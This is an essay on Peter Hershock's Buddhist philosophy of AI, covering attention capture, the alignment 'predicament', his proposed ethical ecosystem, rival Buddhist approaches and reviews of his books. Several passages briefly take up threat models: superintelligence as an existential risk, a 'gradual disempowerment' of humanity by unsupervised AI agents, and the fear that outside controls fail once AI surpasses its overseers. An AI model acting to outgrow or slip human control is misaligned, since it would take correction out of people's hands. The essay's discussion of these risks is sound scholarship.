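# Peter D. Hershock's place in Buddhist and comparative AI ethics

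## What Hershock argues about AI

Peter D. Hershock is an American philosopher who draws on Buddhist thought to examine technology, and much of his work since about 2017 concerns artificial intelligence. His central claim is that the main danger of AI comes from conflicts in human values, both within a person and between societies. AI systems act on those values so quickly and widely that they intensify the conflicts. Hershock thinks a machine that did exactly what its designers and users wanted would not remove this danger and could make it worse.

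Hershock took his doctorate in Asian and comparative philosophy at the University of Hawai'i, according to AI & Faith, which he advises. His career has centred on the East-West Center in Honolulu, where he directed the Asian Studies Development Program. American University's speaker page, *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*, lists his current post as adjunct senior fellow. His interest in technology goes back to a trip to Bali in the mid-1980s. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he recalls children there who could discuss the American television series *MacGyver* but did not know the *Mahābhārata*, a great epic of their own Hindu tradition. He concluded that media technology had become a force that colonised consciousness.

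*Reinventing the Wheel* (1999), his first book on technology, grew out of that thought. He later spent six months in China on a fellowship, which persuaded him that the rest of the world would follow the country's rapid move to smartphones and social media. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), his main book on AI, he set out what he thought was at stake. In *Consciousness Mattering* (2023), he treats brains, bodies, environments and cultures as infrastructure for consciousness, which he does not confine to the head. If he is right, a system that rearranges people's surroundings also affects their minds.

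### The Buddhist groundwork

The teaching of interdependence holds that nothing exists on its own. Hershock (2020), in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, gives it a strong reading, in which relations are more basic than the things they relate and an individual is an abstraction from those relations. Conversation is a rough example, since no one is a speaker or listener until it begins, and both people change somewhat as it goes on. Hershock knows that this view runs against ordinary experience. In a published dialogue with Theodoor Richard, *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (2022), he compares it to the discovery that the Earth moves, after which people still saw the sun rise but learned to act on what they knew.

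Hershock uses "karma" to mean the way sustained values, intentions and actions shape the experience that follows, rather than the popular sense of cosmic repayment, often in a later life. Someone who cares above all about winning arguments, for example, will get good at arguing, attract people who like a fight, and end up in a life full of quarrels that call for still more skill at winning. Hershock presents karma in this sense as a truth about the cosmos, which some readers may doubt, but most of what he says about AI depends only on the more modest claim that habits of wanting and acting shape the world in which people go on to want and act. The teaching is also hopeful, because people can change what they value.

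Hershock also draws on the bodhisattva, the ideal figure of Mahāyāna Buddhism, the branch most common in East Asia. A bodhisattva vows to work to free all beings from suffering, from within whatever situation arises. Hershock emphasizes skill. He translates the Buddhist term *upāya*, usually rendered as "skilful means", as "responsive virtuosity". He has in mind a musician whose great performance sets a new standard of playing. Similarly, he takes *kuśala*, often translated as "wholesome", to mean excellent, so that merely good conduct falls short. Buddhist tradition lists six qualities for a bodhisattva to perfect, including generosity, patience and wisdom. Hershock thinks trained attention is the most important of the six at present.

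### From amplified values to the ethical singularity

Hershock's argument about AI begins with a distinction between tools and technologies. A smartphone is a tool. It sits in one place and does particular jobs, and its owner can put it down. Communications technology is the whole system of factories, marketing, habits and expectations around the phone, which people take part in rather than simply use. In *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology*, Hershock (2020) says that people have "exit rights" from tools but no effective ones from technologies. He illustrates the difference with guns. Safer locks may stop a child from firing one by accident, but they don't change how weapons technology has made harming someone from a distance look like a reasonable option.

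Hershock uses "intelligent technology" to mean the combined system of AI, big data, connected devices and the people who use them. He calls machine learning systems active amplifiers of human values, whereas all earlier technologies were passive conductors. A telephone line, for example, carries a kind word and a threat equally well without adding to either. Machine learning systems infer what people seem to want, find new ways of delivering it, and improve with practice. Hershock also argues that they lack the caution that living things evolved under the threat of death. A learning algorithm responds only to the risk of being wrong, so it can pursue a goal with great ingenuity without accounting for what else might go badly.

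Hershock starts with attention, citing the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Newspapers and broadcasters had long sold their audiences' attention to advertisers, but they knew little about any one reader. Online, companies can record what holds each person's attention and for how long. With enough of these records, they can predict what people will do, believe and desire. A company that also decides what people see next can make some of its own predictions come true. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) calls the first ability an "epistemic" power, a power to know, and the second an "ontic" power, a power to make things so.

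On the podcast The Good Robot, Hershock compared recommendation systems, which steer people without force, to electrodes in the brain. A surgeon can use an electrode to make a patient's hand rise, and the patient, asked why, will make up a reason and believe it. Hershock claimed that algorithms now steer behaviour with much the same precision. This is an overstatement on the evidence he gives, which shows what electrodes do but not how precisely a ranking system can steer anyone. The comparison is useful in suggesting that a person nudged by a system may, like the patient, sincerely report a free choice.

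Hershock next argues that people who lose freedom of attention also lose freedom of intention. By freedom of attention he means the trained ability to direct one's own attention. To form an intention, a person has to keep a possible action in mind long enough to ask whether it is worth doing, and strong desire cuts that short. Hershock doesn't object to desire itself. He follows the Buddhist distinction between *taṇhā*, craving that compels, and *chanda*, the desire that moves someone to practise and improve. But if a system keeps renewing a person's craving, they never get the chance to ask whether an action is worth doing, and they come to act out of habit.

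Hershock's argument depends heavily on this step, which he supports mostly by reasoning about what attention is for. He offers no measurements of how far people's attention has weakened. He concedes that magicians, musicians and priests have always captured attention, and that no company yet holds all of anyone's attention. But he argues that the scale, speed and precision with which companies now capture it are new.

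Hershock defines ethics as "the art of human course correction", the use of shared intelligence to judge aims as well as to reach them. People need this correction more as conflicts among values are amplified, but they are less able to carry it out when their attention is captured. He warns of the ethical singularity, a point past which humanity will have no more chance of escaping its own conflicts than light has of escaping a black hole.

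Hershock defines the "ethical singularity" in two ways that do not obviously match. He describes it as the point at which judging between systems of values becomes infinitely important, by analogy with a mathematical function that goes to infinity, and also as the point at which the room for correction collapses. The two definitions may fit together if each chance for correction becomes more valuable as fewer remain. Either way, the term is a metaphor, and Hershock names no quantity that anyone could track to see how close the point is. He allows for a better outcome, in which the speed of intelligent technology forces people to face their conflicts sooner and deal with them.

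### A video feed as a karmic engine

A woman might open a video app to learn how to fix a leaking tap, watch one clip to the end, let the next one run, and skip a third. The app logs all of this and uses it to rank what she sees next. The next day's ranking therefore builds on choices she made from a menu the app had already ranked. After a month, her history shows a marked taste for home renovations that go disastrously wrong. The viewing record alone cannot show whether she always had this taste or the feed developed it. The difference hardly matters to the business, because a prediction is just as accurate if the viewer's taste shifts to match it.

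Hershock describes the general pattern behind this loop as a spiral of wanting. To get better at getting what they want, people have to get better at wanting, which requires never being quite content with what they get. The feed closely fits this description. If the woman had felt satisfied once the tap stopped dripping, she would have put the phone away, and the company would have earned nothing more from her that evening. It profits from what Hershock calls "desire turnover", the quick replacement of one want by the next. Karma, in his sense, runs from values through actions to experience and back to values. The feed drives this cycle faster than the woman would on her own, so he calls such systems "karmic engines".

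The conflicts arise because she also wants to sleep and meant to ring her sister. Those wishes produce no viewing data, so the engine strengthens only her wish to keep watching. Across a population, it strengthens larger differences in the same way. Her neighbour, who votes the other way, gets a feed shaped by his anger, and the two of them have less and less common ground to argue from.

Hershock distinguishes between tools and technologies. A social media app is a tool that a user can delete, but her local news, her friends' plans and her plumber's advertising may all still run through feeds. He still thinks users can act, and in the AI & Faith interview he suggests "digital fasting" for individuals and "data strikes" for groups, arguing that the systems cannot improve without people's data.

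### The alignment problem and the alignment predicament

A well-meaning company might try to fix the feed by asking viewers the next morning which clips they were glad to have seen, and ranking clips by the answers. Hershock would count that as work on the "alignment problem", the technical task of making AI systems deliver what designers and users want. He thinks this task is worth doing but says it will not be enough.

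His reason lies in the difference between a problem and a predicament. People facing a problem know beforehand what would count as a solution, but people facing a predicament do not, because their own ends conflict. Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay based on Hershock's scholarship, describes cutting the carbon emissions of cars as a problem, which electric cars help to solve, and climate change as a predicament, because economic, environmental, political and cultural values conflict. Hershock had made the same comparison in a lecture at Harvard, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy* (2020), saying that humanity has understood the climate for fifty years and has had much of the technology it needs, but still has not acted. In his view, people cannot solve a predicament but can "resolve" it by understanding where the conflict comes from and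 committing to a different ordering of values.

The repaired feed shows what he means. Once the company asks viewers what they really value, somebody must decide whether the woman's morning judgement outranks her evening one, and how much weight to give her children, the advertisers or a government that dislikes certain clips. Better engineering can only carry out that decision. Hershock finds the same gap in the many published codes of AI ethics. Nearly all endorse "human-centred" AI in line with human values, but they generally do not specify which values or their order of priority. At Harvard he called the push for alignment "a really good response to the wrong concern". In the dialogue with Richard he was blunter, saying he finds the prospect of an AI that embodies human values frightening, given what people have done in the name of those values.

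### Why he wants an ethical ecosystem

Hershock rejects the idea that the world should agree on one set of values for AI and build to it. He argues that every ethical system has blind spots, and that the major Western traditions took shape before anyone had to think about machines that adapt to their users. He says the same of current Chinese efforts to base AI ethics on Confucian thought.

Hershock also does not want a simple collection of viewpoints, and he distinguishes variety from diversity. Variety is the number of different things present. A zoo has variety that visitors can see at a glance and the director can increase by ordering more species, but the species do nothing for one another. In an ecosystem, species feed, shelter and limit one another, and their differences keep the whole healthy. Hershock reserves the word "diversity" for cases like this, where things differ *for* one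 another as well as *from* one another. An AI ethics panel with a seat for every religion and region would therefore have variety, but it would have diversity only if the members' differences improved the conduct of all of them.

Hershock uses the term "ethical ecosystem" for many ethical systems that remain different and contribute to one another. He expects contributions from Western liberalism and communitarianism, Confucian and Islamic thought, indigenous traditions, and Buddhism, and he offers the bodhisattva as one ideal of character among several. The proposal responds fairly directly to his diagnosis, because if the trouble is a conflict among values, imposing one party's values would only continue the conflict. But he gives no procedure for cases in which two traditions demand opposite things of the same machine. He expects people to improvise, and he wants them to do so with responsive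 virtuosity.

### How his view of superintelligence moved

Hershock developed much of this argument in reply to people who worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and might pursue its own ends. He argued that the ethical singularity would come first. In February 2020 he told his Harvard audience that nobody knew whether superintelligence was 50, 200 or 1,000 years away, but that the ethical singularity was perhaps ten or twenty years away. In the 2022 dialogue he kept that estimate for the ethical singularity and said that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence were "still nowhere near" arriving. He repeatedly called concern about superintelligence prudent, and in the October 2020 working paper on risk he wrote that superintelligence might well make humans obsolete or extinct.

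The later statement comes from the abstract of a talk, "Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?", in which Hershock calls the existential risks of artificial superintelligence "undeniable". He gave the talk at American University in Washington on 23 October 2025. The university's listing, *McDowell Conferences & Fellows*, and the day's programme, *The 26th McDowell Conference*, both give that date and place him on the afternoon panel.

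Between 2022 and 2025, Hershock dropped the reassurance that superintelligence was distant. The abstract sets no date for superintelligence, so it does not show that he now expects it soon. He does not explain the change in the abstract, but the most likely reason is the rapid progress of AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The change seems recent, because his January 2025 essay still reserved the phrase "existential risk" for the attention economy and did not discuss superintelligence.

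He has made the new concern part of his old argument. In the abstract, he writes of turning existential risks into "evolutionary opportunities" and of aligning AI with human "intentional freedom", the freedom of intention he had defended since 2020. In another abstract, for the Society for Asian and Comparative Philosophy's *Keynote Speaker*, he pairs artificial general intelligence with climate disruption and treats both as spurs to an ethical change as large as the step from biological to cultural evolution. The Buddhism & AI Initiative's essay comes a little closer to the usual concerns of AI safety, discussing AI agents that work for long stretches without supervision and a "gradual disempowerment" of humanity. Even there, the disempowerment does not require machines to rebel, because people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer direct their attention well enough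 to take any of them back.

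## How he differs from Hongladarom, Vallor and other Buddhist approaches

Hershock is one of several thinkers who have applied Buddhist ideas to AI, and they disagree about who should act on those ideas. Hershock assigns the ethical work mainly to society as a whole. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, assigns it first to the people who build and regulate machines. The philosopher Shannon Vallor combines Buddhist ideas with Greek and Confucian ones in a theory of good character. A more recent group of researchers wants to build Buddhist ideas into AI models.

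### Hongladarom's machine enlightenment

Hongladarom, who reviewed Hershock's main book on AI in 2022, starts from two senses of the word "good". A good car may be one that rarely breaks down, or one that people make and use ethically. In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), he explained that Thai has a separate word for each sense, but that Buddhism, like Plato and Aristotle, closely connects them. In *The ethics of AI and robotics*, Hongladarom (2020) turned this connection into a standard for technology, "machine enlightenment", which combines technical and ethical excellence. A system that recognised faces flawlessly for a secret police force would not meet this standard, nor would a well-meant system that kept confusing one person with another.

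He uses the term as a metaphor. In the interview he called the idea of a machine actually becoming enlightened absurd, though he added "perhaps in the next 100 years, who knows!" Buddhists organise their rules of conduct around enlightenment even though few, if any, will reach it in one lifetime. He thinks guidelines for machines need a similar goal. An engineer with only a list of rules can follow them all without knowing their purpose.

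His example is a Thai company that develops facial recognition. The technology has benefits, he said, but it can invade privacy and shift power from citizens to the state. He wants a code of conduct that lawmakers can turn into law, strong enough to deter abuse without crippling innovation. He admitted that a code drawn from Buddhist ethics would look much like the European Union's, since both would require privacy, transparency and accountability. He thinks a Buddhist code would have more substance because it would address inclusion and inequality more closely.

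Hongladarom bases AI ethics on the relief of suffering. In his 2024 essay *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, he complains that published guidelines lack a theory. One inventory had counted 167 of them by April 2020. Thailand's puts national economic competitiveness first and a Chinese one includes harmony, but the drafters do not explain why either belongs there. He finds Kantian ethics too abstract for Asian settings, and he thinks utilitarianism, with its stress on pleasure, leaves out what makes life meaningful. He proposes starting from the fact that everyone wants to be happy and avoid suffering. On that basis, a camera network would have to be justified by the suffering it relieves, and the maker's profit or a ministry's convenience would not be enough.

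In his 2021 review of *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*, which shares the book's title, James J. Hughes credited Hongladarom with "wide familiarity" with an enormous literature and said that he uses Buddhist ideas to provide "pointers" to ethical AI. The word "pointers" fits the facial recognition case. Cameras that help find a lost child may also frighten people away from a protest, and the premise that everyone wants to avoid suffering does not settle how to weigh these effects.

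### Vallor's virtues and McRae's question

In her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor argues that nobody can foresee what new technologies will do, especially in combination, well enough to rely on fixed rules or forecasts of consequences. She puts character first because people with good judgement can respond to whatever comes up. She describes twelve "technomoral virtues", character traits that people need to live well with new technologies, such as honesty, self-control, care and civility. Climate change and new diseases cross borders, so she wants a global virtue ethic, and she looks for its foundations in Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism. These traditions disagree about the good life, but all hold that people can become better through practice.

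In *Technology and the Virtues*, a reply to critics that shares its title with her book, Vallor (2017) explains that the virtues are old traits adapted to new conditions. For example, a conscientious citizen could once stay informed by turning on the nightly news, but now needs different habits to do so. She wants people to design better technologies rather than retreat from them. But she also suspects that if technology disrupts social life too fast, people will no longer be able to form moral habits at all, and she thinks innovators should respect that limit.

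Emily McRae (2018), in *Finding a place for buddhism in the ethics of the future*, welcomed Vallor's use of Buddhism because philosophers who write about virtue still rarely look beyond Aristotle. But McRae, a scholar of Buddhism, also asked whether it contributed anything substantial to the theory or, as Vallor restated the question, whether it was "more than just an ornamental feature" of an Aristotelian project. McRae pointed out that Buddhist ethics spans continents and millennia, which makes it an odd match for the work of one Greek thinker. Buddhism also teaches that people have no permanent self, so it is unclear what a virtuous character would belong to. McRae also thought Vallor had confused the Buddhist goal of spiritual liberation with self-cultivation.

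Vallor replied that Buddhism was essential. She argued that readers who meet virtue only through Aristotle tend to assume he invented it, and that a global ethic based only on the Greeks would be like a survey of world architecture that covered only columns and friezes. She added that Buddhism attends to suffering and vulnerability, to which Aristotle was "damnably inattentive." On the self, she answered that practical ethics needs only the ordinary, apparent person, who has memories and habits and can change them over a lifetime. She accepted McRae's suggestion to make more of *bodhicitta*, the Mahāyāna resolve to seek awakening for the sake of all beings, as a basis for the virtues of care and moral attention.

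This reply gives Buddhism a substantive role in correcting what Aristotle overlooks, but it is less convincing on whether the theory needs anything that only Buddhists believe. Vallor says her framework is not itself a Buddhist ethic, and it would hold even if the Buddhist doctrine of the self were false. She could fairly answer that an ethic for people of many cultures should not depend on a doctrine that most of them reject.

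### Lin and contemplative AI

In *All about the human*, Chien-Te Lin (2023) starts from the premise that robots cannot suffer and have no conscience. Lin therefore accepts an ethics *about* robots, which guides people in making and using them, but rejects an ethics *for* robots, which would address them as moral agents. If a care robot dropped a patient, people would be at fault. Lin still thinks that people have duties towards robots, and hopes that they will grow spiritually by recognising how far humans and AI depend on each other. However, someone who expected a future machine to suffer and have a conscience could accept Lin's reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

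Contemplative AI, an approach researchers proposed in 2025, comes close to the ethics for robots that Lin rejects. Its developers want models to monitor their own reasoning (mindfulness), treat their goals as open to revision (emptiness), stop treating self and others as opposed (non-duality) and try to relieve all suffering (boundless care). They fear that outside controls will fail once AI surpasses its overseers, so they want good conduct to come from the way a model understands the world. A system willing to revise its goals, for instance, should be less likely to pursue a mistaken one regardless of the consequences. They suggest building the principles into a model's architecture, the written charter that guides its training, or the rewards it receives for its reasoning.

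Their first tests used only prompts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests, once on their own and once with each of six sets of contemplative instructions. GPT-4o then graded the answers out of 100. The average rose from 59.4 for the bare requests to 74.7 with all four principles combined, a gain of nearly one standard deviation. Emptiness alone raised the average to 64.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

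The gain is hard to read as an improvement in safety. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the grade, and a model that has just been told to show compassion will naturally sound more empathetic. The researchers also did not include a control prompt that only told the model to think carefully about harm. The closest prompt was mainly about the model's biases, the possible harms and the limits of its knowledge. It raised the average to 68.9, achieving more than half of the full gain, so much of the benefit may have come from reflection of any kind.

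The researchers also tried the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They reported that the prompts raised cooperation by more than seven standard deviations. In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the pseudonymous developer Shimo found effects of only 0.18 to 1.11 in single runs on three other models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues have built software to run such comparisons quickly as new models appear (*Toward Contemplative LLM*, 2026), but in July 2026 they were still developing the part that handles contemplative prompts.

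### Who should do the ethical work

These approaches would address facial recognition differently. Hongladarom would have the company and the legislature act through a legally binding code. Vallor would look to the character of everyone involved. She says of care robots that the virtues of their designers, users and regulators will determine whether the machines improve human caring or erode it. The developers of contemplative AI would want the system itself to detect harm and hold back. Hershock would ask what people want from the power to identify anyone at any time. People value both security and privacy, and even a system with no technical faults could intensify the conflict between them.

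Even if a code of conduct requires accountability, somebody still has to decide how much privacy to give up for safety. Hershock addresses this difficulty, which a code can hide. The weakness of his answer is that when a whole society is responsible, in practice no one may take responsibility. A campaigner in Bangkok can take Hongladarom's demands to the company's office, but no single organization can receive a demand that society reorder its values. Hershock's proposed data strikes give people something to do, but they would work less well against cameras than against apps, because it is hard to avoid having one's face recorded in the street.

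Vallor also thinks private virtue will not be enough. In her reply, she agreed with another critic, Don Howard, that finance, transport and communications now operate on a planetary scale and call for civic virtues that communities exercise together. But she was unsure whether a company could have a character of its own, or only employees with good characters. Hershock has less reason to doubt that a company can have a character, because he regards even an individual as an abstraction from relations. A company's settled habits of wanting and acting could therefore count as karma, just as a person's do.

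Vallor and Hershock both give reasons against leaving the work to machines. Vallor flatly rejected the philosopher Howard Curzer's claim that people need the virtue of care less as technology takes over caring tasks. She thinks care is a skill people need to flourish. Hershock worries that people who hand over their decisions will lose the attention they would need to take them back. A compassionate chatbot that worked as intended could still leave its users with less practice at compassion. Developers of contemplative AI could accept this and still defend their project, because a powerful system without compassion might be far more dangerous.

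### Whether a machine could be a moral subject

A Buddhist cannot exclude machines from morality just because they have no self, since Buddhism holds that people have no permanent self either. Lin therefore appeals to suffering and conscience, while Hongladarom appeals to consciousness, which he does not expect any machine to have soon.

The developers of contemplative AI set the question aside. They think a model could have working equivalents of their principles without experiencing anything, though they leave open whether full wisdom requires consciousness. Vallor's remarks on organisations suggest a stricter standard. She observed that most virtue traditions require appropriate beliefs, feelings and motives as well as reliably good conduct. By that standard, GPT-4o's higher scores would be evidence only of better conduct.

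Hershock's main argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, because a video feed can strengthen a viewer's craving either way. But his view that consciousness is not confined to the head implies that nobody could determine whether a machine was conscious by examining the machine alone.

### One shared ethic or many

Hershock, Hongladarom and Lin have signed the same manifesto, but Hershock and Hongladarom differ sharply over what a global ethic should rest on. Hongladarom thinks all cultures can share one foundation, because people everywhere live in the same material world and want to avoid suffering. An ethic that starts from a correct understanding of that world should therefore be acceptable to everyone. For him, that understanding includes emptiness, the Buddhist teaching that things have no fixed nature of their own. Nobody would have to become a Buddhist or even use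 Buddhist words, just as people can use a meditation app that never mentions the Buddha. Each country could then add norms suited to its own conditions.

Hershock's ethical ecosystem depends on the differences between traditions, whereas Hongladarom said on The Good Robot that people of different religions should not emphasize their differences when they talk. Hongladarom thinks the differences are permanent but that cooperation begins from what the religions share.

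Hongladarom's plan would be easier to write into a treaty, but there may be less common ground than he thinks. He cites the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who observed that television viewers may sympathise with foreign protesters carrying signs for "justice" and still disagree with them about what justice requires. Governments could disagree about suffering in the same way once they have to decide whose suffering counts most. Emptiness is even more contentious, since anyone who believes in an immortal soul is likely to reject it. Hongladarom also wonders how economic competitiveness could be an ethical principle, yet he explains its place in the Thai guideline as an understandable response to local conditions. It is hard to see what his foundation would exclude if it can accommodate that principle.

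Vallor's position lies between theirs. Like Hershock, she expects some accounts of the good life to remain irreconcilable, but she wants shared norms for matters that affect the whole planet. She compares this to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share civic virtues and keep their own customs. Her plan would give regulators something definite to agree on without requiring agreement about the nature of reality. Hershock's ecosystem does not yet give them that. But people who use the same word, such as "honesty", may disagree about who exemplifies it.

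The developers of contemplative AI hope to add Taoist, Stoic, Sufi, Indigenous and other sources to their mainly Buddhist ones. A charter with maxims from ten traditions would have what Hershock calls variety, but the traditions would not necessarily contribute anything to one another. A company that trained a single model on that charter and released it worldwide would in practice give all its users the same ethic.

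### What Buddhism adds to Hershock's case

McRae's question to Vallor applies to Hershock too, because he also draws on Confucian and Socratic thought. Much of his case could be made without Buddhism. Confucians also understand people through their relationships, and Socrates asked people whether their aims were worth having. A philosopher who drew only on these two traditions could still argue that better engineering will not settle a conflict of values, and could still want many traditions to contribute to the ethics of AI.

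The idea that desire can outrun satisfaction also appears in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates compares the soul of a person with unlimited appetites to a leaking jar. Buddhism adds the karmic cycle, which explains how the dissatisfaction continues, and a training for interrupting that cycle through attention, which is also what a video feed acts on. Hershock's Buddhism therefore matters most to his view of AI if he is right that companies are weakening people's control of their attention. If he is wrong, he still has an argument about conflicting values, but he could have made most of it from Confucian or Socratic premises.

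## Reviews and criticisms of his work

Hongladarom reviewed Hershock's main book on AI in the 14-page *A Review of Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2022), published in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*. The journal had already published reviews of two of Hershock's other books. Steven Heine reviewed *Liberating Intimacy* in *Ch'an Enlightenment and Social Virtuosity* (1998), and Seth Clippard reviewed *Valuing Diversity* in *Buddhist Reflection on a More Equitable Future* (2016).

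### The argument over his Buddhist sources

Scholars were arguing about Hershock's use of Buddhist texts long before he wrote about AI. *Liberating Intimacy* (1996) is about Chan, the Chinese school of Buddhism that became Zen in Japan. Hershock argued that enlightenment in Chan is social, a quality of the way people respond to one another, whereas many readers think of it as something that happens inside one person's mind.

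John R. McRae, a scholar of Chan at Indiana University (not the Emily McRae who questioned Vallor), reviewed the book for the *Journal of Asian Studies*. His *Book Review* (1997) called it intriguing but "rendered useless by methodological shortcomings". Hershock replied in the journal's letters pages, *Communications to the Editor*. By his summary, McRae had accused him of ignoring other scholarship on Chan, relying on a handful of sources, reading his own ideas into them, and failing to separate the Chan masters from the texts that tradition attributes to them.

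In his reply, Hershock mostly defended the kind of book he had written, saying he had wanted to learn *from* Chan teachers and not only *about* them. He compared a fully annotated study to jazz musicology and his own book to improvising in a club. He also argued that standards borrowed from the natural sciences could "colonise" Buddhist studies, since Buddhists have long refused to separate theory from practice. One of his examples was Huineng, the Chan master who, according to legend, was an illiterate wood-seller awakened by overhearing a few verses.

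McRae conceded that he might have done better to judge the book as creative philosophy, for which he thought Hershock had "abundant gifts". But he held that a philosopher must also know the work of others in the field and must first be sure what the texts say. He noted that Hershock had printed the Chinese character for "revolve" instead of the one for "transmit", an error he called trivial in itself but troubling in a book that cited so little work in Asian languages. He also thought that Hershock's ideas came from a widely available reading of early Buddhism and had little to do with Chan in particular.

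Hershock is right that whether a book helps someone to practise does not depend on its footnotes. But he also made a claim about what Chan teachers meant, and testing that claim requires the kind of evidence McRae asked for.

In *Social Virtuosity in Ch'an Buddhism*, Brook Ziporyn (1998) called Hershock's book "a work of relentless originality and possibly epoch-making importance". Other scholars had come to treat the strange sayings of Chan masters as an ideological smokescreen, and Ziporyn welcomed a reading that took them seriously as philosophy. He warned that any such rereading risks "fanciful looseness", but credited Hershock with knowing this.

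Two of Ziporyn's reservations are relevant to Hershock's later work on AI. Hershock interpreted *wu-wei*, a Chinese term often translated as "non-action", as acting without reference to conventional precedent. Ziporyn observed that writers often use the term to mean the opposite, unthinking accord with convention. Responsive virtuosity depends on improvisation, so the Chinese sources may support it less than Hershock supposes. Ziporyn also thought that Hershock took "social" too literally. If relations make up all experience, a monk meditating alone in a cell is as deeply involved with others as two people talking. Hershock's AI ethics comes closer to this view because it begins with each person training their attention.

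These disputes do little to weaken his case about AI, because a video feed would strengthen a viewer's cravings whatever *wu-wei* meant in medieval China. The disputes matter more to a reader who trusts the argument because it is Buddhist.

In a review of *Reinventing the Wheel*, Hershock's first book on technology, Michael C. Barnhart (2001) used the example of a sledgehammer to explain Hershock's idea of "technologies of control". The hammer makes rocks easier to break, so their size and shape depend more on what the person swinging it wants, and that person no longer feels the stone. Computers go further by reducing everything to pressing buttons. Hershock feared that people in such a world would become narcissistic, because they would see their own wants everywhere, and nihilistic, because they would not know why they wanted those things.

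Barnhart noted that people had made the same complaints about cars, television and modern medicine. He read Hershock as saying that information technology only perfected a form that had been developing for some time. Hershock now says that AI, unlike every earlier technology, actively amplifies what people want. He had earlier applied a similar diagnosis to global markets. A 2016 review of the collection *Buddhist Responses to Globalization* quotes him on the blurred line between freedom of choice and "compulsions to choose". Recommendation systems learn what people want, which the computers of 1999 mostly did not, so his old description may fit AI better than it fitted those computers. A sceptic could still suspect him of finding the same fault in each new technology.

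### Whether the work is too abstract

Readers could also complain that Hershock is too abstract to be useful, though none of the reviewers quoted above makes this criticism of his work on AI. In the dialogue with Richard, he describes learning as "collaboratively advancing the coherent differentiation of matter and what matters". A teacher could agree with this and still not know what to change in a lesson. The language also makes his claims hard to test. He defines relational equity as the pursuit of "ever-greater qualities of inclusion", and two schools with opposite policies could both say they were pursuing it.

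In his defence, Hershock sometimes reaches definite judgements from these abstract terms that others would reject. Richard cited the economist E. F. Schumacher, who wanted schools to teach young people what to do as well as how to do it. Hershock thought this presumptuous. He said past generations would have told their successors to burn more fossil fuel and educate women for domestic life. He wants schools to give students the intellectual, emotional and physical resources to decide such matters for themselves.

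His idea of equity has consequences too. He thinks compensating people for bad luck is better than ignoring them, but no longer enough. A school that gave its poorest pupils laptops would be compensating them, but to satisfy Hershock it would also have to change what those pupils could contribute to the class and how much the others valued it. A head teacher could disagree with that, which suggests that the idea has some content. It is harder to show this for his claim that relations are more basic than things, because it is hard to name a school policy that follows from that claim but not from a weaker one.

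### What a designer could do with it

Richard called Hershock's book a landmark study. He asked Hershock how to understand its relational Buddhism "more concretely" and how it fitted with the Buddhist ideal of individual awakening. Hershock replied that people become admirable individuals by improving the relationships they are already in. He said that Buddhist practices help people examine their own values, and that resolving the predicament of AI will take "continuous ethical improvisation". When Richard asked what comes next, Hershock said that the next steps "will have to be improvised", though he mentioned that his book had some thoughts on data governance and education.

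Hershock had earlier distinguished looking up information on a phone from the hard work of making knowledge one's own. He denied that any universal curriculum could produce "virtuosic graduates", and his model was the Buddha, who taught each learner differently. Richard offered a practice that schools could adopt right away, which is to meditate at the start of each class. He does this with his university students and finds that their discussions of ethics go deeper, though this is one teacher's impression, with no comparison group.

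A detailed plan requires an agreed goal, which people in a predicament do not have. This is the best reply to the criticism that Hershock's emphasis on improvisation is impractical. Improvisation also takes method. Jazz musicians can respond to surprises on stage because they have spent years practising scales. But they also have teachers, and listeners who can hear a wrong note. Hershock has not described who would teach technology companies to improvise or recognise their mistakes, and a regulator cannot make improvising well a condition of a licence.

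In his 2025 essay, Hershock came closer to giving instructions, setting out four directions for an ethical redesign of AI. AI systems should support intelligent human practices instead of gradually replacing them with "smart services". They should foster concentration rather than distraction, and promote freedom of attention and of intention. They should also create environments where people can work at "appreciative and contributory virtuosity", which roughly means skill in valuing others and in adding something that others value.

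Suppose a charity worker uses a company's AI writing assistant to apply for grants. She types a line and gets a finished application. Under Hershock's first direction, the assistant would ask her what the money is for, show her where her draft is vague, and suggest wording only when she wanted it. To test whether this supported her skill, the company could give some users the old version and others the new, then ask them all to write an application unaided after six months. It could publish the results each year, and the charity could cancel its contract if its staff were getting worse at writing.

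She may not welcome this from the company. She has forty applications to finish and doesn't want to become a better writer, and a colleague with dyslexia may need a full draft to do the job at all. The practice she cares about is running a food bank, and finished drafts give her more time for it. Hershock does not explain how a designer should choose which practice to support, and in this case the whole design depends on that choice.

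Concentration is easier to design for. The assistant could hold its suggestions until she asked for them and never send notifications to bring her back. The company could count interruptions per hour and promise to stay below a limit. It should not measure concentration by time spent in the app, because three hours at the screen might reflect either absorption or compulsion.

Freedom of intention is harder to check. The assistant could ask her to write down what she wants to say before she begins, and ask the next day whether the application says it. But the assistant may have changed her mind in between, and she would then sincerely answer yes, like the patient in Hershock's comparison who explains a movement the surgeon caused. A better test would give groups of users differently slanted suggestions and compare their opinions afterwards. If the opinions followed the slant, the company would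 know its product was steering people. A regulator could require the test and set a limit on the effect.

The last direction gives designers much less guidance. Hershock thinks virtuosity continually raises the standard by which it is judged, so a fixed score would not measure it properly. Experienced grant officers could judge whether an applicant had found something new to offer, but no company can guarantee that its customers will become virtuosos.

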